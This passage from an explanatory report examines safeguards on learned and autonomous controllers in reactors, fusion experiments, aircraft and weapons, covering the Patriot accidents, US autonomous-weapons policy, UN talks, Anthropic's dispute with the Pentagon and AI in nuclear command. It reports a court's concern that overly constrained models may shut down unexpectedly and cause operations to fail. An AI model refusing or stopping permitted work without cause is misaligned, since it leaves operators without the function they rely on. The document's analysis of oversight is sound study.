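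The model ran in software that linked computers in Idaho and Virginia to the reactor. Signals take tens of milliseconds to travel that far, and the network at TCV could act hundreds of times in that interval. The delay was acceptable because the model's task was to smooth out small fluctuations in power. In a reactor at steady power, a small fraction of the neutrons appear seconds after the fission that caused them, which slows the reactor's response to small changes.

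Designers can also use delayed neutrons to limit the harm a bad command could do. In uranium fuel, about 0.65 per cent of neutrons are delayed. If the auxiliary rod's whole range of movement changes the reaction by much less than that, even the worst command raises the power slowly enough for the shutdown system to respond. A larger rod could remove this protection. The arrangement worked in the demonstration, but the reactor was very small and the task was easy, so the result provides little evidence of how a learned controller would handle a large power plant during a fault.

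Some danger also remains after a large reactor shuts down. Immediately after shutdown, the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat, so pumps or natural circulation must keep cooling it. A learned controller that ran the cooling system would need a separate safeguard for that function.

Researchers have worked on learned reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). Several studies found that reinforcement learning followed changes in demanded power better than a simple fixed controller. Governments and companies are now investing more in the idea. Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft's partnership with the US Department of Energy includes work on automating reactor control.

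Commercial nuclear plants mostly use AI for paperwork. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), which summarises an *IEEE Spectrum* report, says most of the 94 American reactors have accepted AI tools for tasks such as searching records and preparing documents for regulators. Trey Lauderdale, who runs one of the suppliers, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has identified eight kinds of possible gap in its regulations for AI, including ones involving critical software and rules that implicitly assume a person will act.

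### How well the guards met the conditions

The table compares the protections in these cases. A guard needs reliable information about the danger, enough time to act and a fallback that leads to safety.

| System | Information without learned components | Time to act | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | Yes, for terrain on the map | Yes, but with little margin | Pulls up, then the pilot must fly on |
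| X-62A | Yes, for the aircraft's own limits; pilots watch for other dangers | Yes for automatic limits, doubtful for pilots at close range | Safety pilot flies the aircraft |
| TCV and DIII-D | Yes for coil currents and position, no for tearing | Often too little to prevent a disruption | The pulse ends, sometimes in a disruption the machine can survive |
| Fusion power plant | Not yet for tearing | Unproven | Ramp-down or pellets, either of which may cause damage |
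| PUR-1 | Yes | Yes, for small power adjustments | Shutdown, with natural cooling |

PUR-1 meets all three conditions, and the X-62A meets them for the limits its safety trips cover. Both would have had this protection without the learned controller, and its reliability does not depend on how the network works. The tokamak experiments ran with weaker protection because their operators could accept losing a pulse and repairing some damage. A power plant's owners could not rely on being able to do that, so they would need either a disruption predictor that engineers can assure or a plasma that stays far enough from its limits to make prediction less important. Staying further from the limits would probably reduce output somewhat, because the pressures that produce the most fusion power are close to those at which the plasma becomes unstable.

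## Weapons and nuclear command

Calls to exclude AI altogether are most common for weapons. The guards on the X-62A and the PUR-1 reactor protect against controllers that go wrong by accident. A weapon also faces an enemy who wants it to go wrong, and it may kill people even when it works properly.

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to Just Security, an online law journal, people routinely confuse such weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

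### Three arguments for a ban

Critics of autonomous weapons make three arguments, one technical, one about responsibility and one moral. Better assurance could fully answer only the technical one.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Attackers can't do this with a weapon whose effects they can't foresee. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Mainly for ethical reasons, the ICRC also proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, and supervision by people who can intervene in time.

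The ICRC sets no figure for how predictable a weapon must be. Suppose states agreed to tolerate one unlawful attack in 1,000. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a weapon met this limit, testers would need about 4,600 trials without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator and perhaps on a test range. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are too unreliable to control weapons because they produce confident errors. She doesn't object to autonomy in general. In 2019 she argued that strictly certifying autonomous weapons would be a better safeguard than insisting on human control, because people under pressure often choose the wrong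 target.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that fighting a war justly requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make mistakes, and the more it learns for itself, the less they determine its choices. The officer who sent it out could neither control nor predict the attack. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, a problem now known as the responsibility gap, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

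One objection to Sparrow is that an officer who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians can be blamed for recklessness. Better assurance would strengthen this objection, since it is fairer to blame an officer for predictable results. But even a very reliable weapon will occasionally kill someone through an unforeseeable fault. People accept such deaths when brakes fail, so Sparrow needs a reason to treat weapons differently, and the usual one is that only a person should decide to kill someone.

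Some people object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". On this view, a machine can't understand what a death means, however accurately it selects targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge, which machines don't feel, so a well-designed weapon might kill fewer civilians. If such weapons do kill fewer, a ban would mean more civilian deaths, but people who hold the moral view can accept that and still object. Their argument is much weaker against weapons that attack only missiles or drones.

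### The American policy of testing and human judgement

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban any type of them. Designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Developers must verify the hardware and software rigorously and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before troops receive it.

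The directive sets no maximum failure rate and does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer could apparently satisfy it by judging when and where to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Safety therefore depends heavily on the testing the policy requires, which may be weakened. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

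The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make parts of the directive law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's draft defence bill includes the directive's requirement for human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would require the department to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, but does not explain what the human judgement would look like. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it.

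### Two Patriot accidents

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how human judgement can fail when time is short. Both involved Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had no link to the wider picture of air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The inquiry also found that the computer's criteria for recognising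 such missiles were broader than the war required.

Even a low error rate can make many alarms false when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Patriot engagements of real ballistic missiles. If Patriot's computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its reports would be wrong.

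On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer told the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired without an order. Whereas people had approved the computer's mistake in the Tornado accident, this time they had removed a safeguard without realising that this would let the computer fire.

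### Guards and enemies

The Patriot accidents happened without any enemy interference. In war, an enemy can use decoys, radar jamming or false navigation signals to corrupt the information a guard relies on, so a failure rate measured in peacetime is a poor guide to the wartime rate. If a weapon misjudges one situation in a million, an enemy who discovers that situation can recreate it repeatedly. Srivastava's self-driving car met snow more often in service than in testing, and an enemy can cause this kind of change in conditions deliberately.

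The directive addresses this problem by requiring tests against adaptive adversaries, but such tests are scarce for generative AI. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible AI, found that only two of the test suites it assessed attempted to simulate an adaptive adversary.

A guard also needs a safe fallback. For a drone that hunts tanks, holding fire is usually safe. For a warship with a missile five seconds away, it can be fatal. Suppose a battery detects an object that is either an enemy missile or a friendly jet. Let p be the probability that it is a missile, M the number of people the missile would kill, and F the number of people in the jet. If the battery never misses, firing causes fewer deaths on average when

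p > F / (M + F)

If the missile would kill 18 soldiers and the jet has a crew of two, the battery should fire whenever the chance of a missile is above 10 per cent. At that threshold, nine out of ten objects it fired at would be friendly jets. A more cautious guard would save some of the jets but more soldiers would die, whereas better identification could save both jets and soldiers.

Defenders of automatic weapons reply that armed forces have relied on some of them, such as warships' close-in guns, for decades within narrow limits. The directive exempts some of these weapons from senior review if operators supervise them and they target equipment, such as missiles, to defend manned bases or vessels against sudden or massed attacks. Radar can measure an object's speed and direction, so engineers can write exact rules for when to fire.

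Even these rules can fail. In 1991 the American battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The automatic gun on a nearby frigate, the *Jarrett*, fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The defenders still have a good case for fast weapons that follow readable rules and attack targets that sensors can reliably identify, but that case gives little support to an opaque weapon that has to distinguish soldiers from farmers.

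### The 2026 talks at the United Nations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. Before the conference, Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

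*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the last night, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both were gone an hour and a half later.

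Guterres objects mainly on principle, and no improvement in reliability would satisfy him. Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons, according to ABC News. One draft of the proposed accord would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary". Even if existing law is enough, states still have to show that each weapon can be used lawfully, which for an opaque weapon raises the technical question of reliability again.

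### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the AI company Anthropic to let it use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic gives different reasons for refusing fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, says that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for them. He adds that such weapons need guardrails that don't yet exist, and says Anthropic offered to help make the systems more reliable. These objections concern the current state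 of the technology, whereas he rejects mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, based part of his argument on risk. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports his example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He thinks an automatic response would be low-risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking object. He also described a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep. These are among the easiest cases to defend, since the targets are machines and waiting may be fatal. But current defences intercept missiles without a language model, so the examples are weak evidence that Claude should control weapons.

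Accounts of the talks differ. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had instead made an offer on missile defence. Michael partly supports their account, saying the company offered exceptions for missiles and drone swarms. He rejected them because he couldn't predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

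The government also argued from principle about who should decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A government can hold this view and still agree with Amodei about the technology.

In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut the company out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws, with opposite results. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a judge in California found "unlawful retaliation". *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.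 Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The majority in Washington mentioned the danger that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. This is also a reliability concern, because a weapon that does not fire at an incoming missile has failed, just like one that fires at a friendly jet. An assurance case would have to limit both kinds of failure.

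### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet centre that watched for American missile launches. New satellites reported one launch and then four more. Missiles from the United States would have arrived in about half an hour, and Soviet leaders would have needed part of that time to decide whether to retaliate.

After about five minutes, Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and flawed, and ground radar had detected nothing. He later said he had been only about 50 per cent sure. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

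Petrov had about five times as long to decide as the Patriot crew, but he also had a second source of information and reasons to distrust the first. His is a single case, remembered because it ended well, so it does not prove that people should stay in control, although it is often cited as proof. A different officer might have passed the alarm on. Designers could turn part of his reasoning into a rule that no alarm counts until a different kind of sensor confirms it. That rule would have worked in 1983, but a person can also notice a problem that no designer expected.

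### Why a nuclear launch is different

Unlike shooting down an incoming missile, launching nuclear weapons doesn't save people from warheads already on their way. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so any safeguard must act before then.

The formula for the Patriot battery also applies here if M is the number of extra deaths caused by waiting and F is the number of deaths in a war started by mistake. If M is one million and F is 100 million, launching makes sense only when the attack is more than 99 per cent likely to be real. A country with submarines that can retaliate later loses little by waiting, which raises the threshold further. Missiles in fixed silos create more pressure to launch quickly, because an attack could destroy them on the ground.

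Warning systems can't easily provide the certainty that a nuclear launch would require. If they raised a false alarm once in ten years and a real attack came once in a thousand years, about 99 per cent of alarms would be false. This is a strong reason not to let any automatic system order a launch, even one whose code people can read, because it would receive the same false alarms.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises, with no means of checking compliance. The Senate committee's defence bill would go further by forbidding the US military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

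A person can have the final say and still depend on AI for everything they know about an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. It asks what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI speeds up a crisis so much that they need AI to keep up. Petrov could compare the satellite warnings with ground radar. If one AI system summarised both, a single error could corrupt both summaries, and an officer might mistake them for independent sources.

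The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. Independent experts would periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways that accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised people could lead to a nuclear weapon being used. The United States completed one such review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Past reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can validate them well enough. The organisation warns that AI may make both assumptions false, so reviewers would have to find out where AI is used in the chain of information and what happens when it is wrong.
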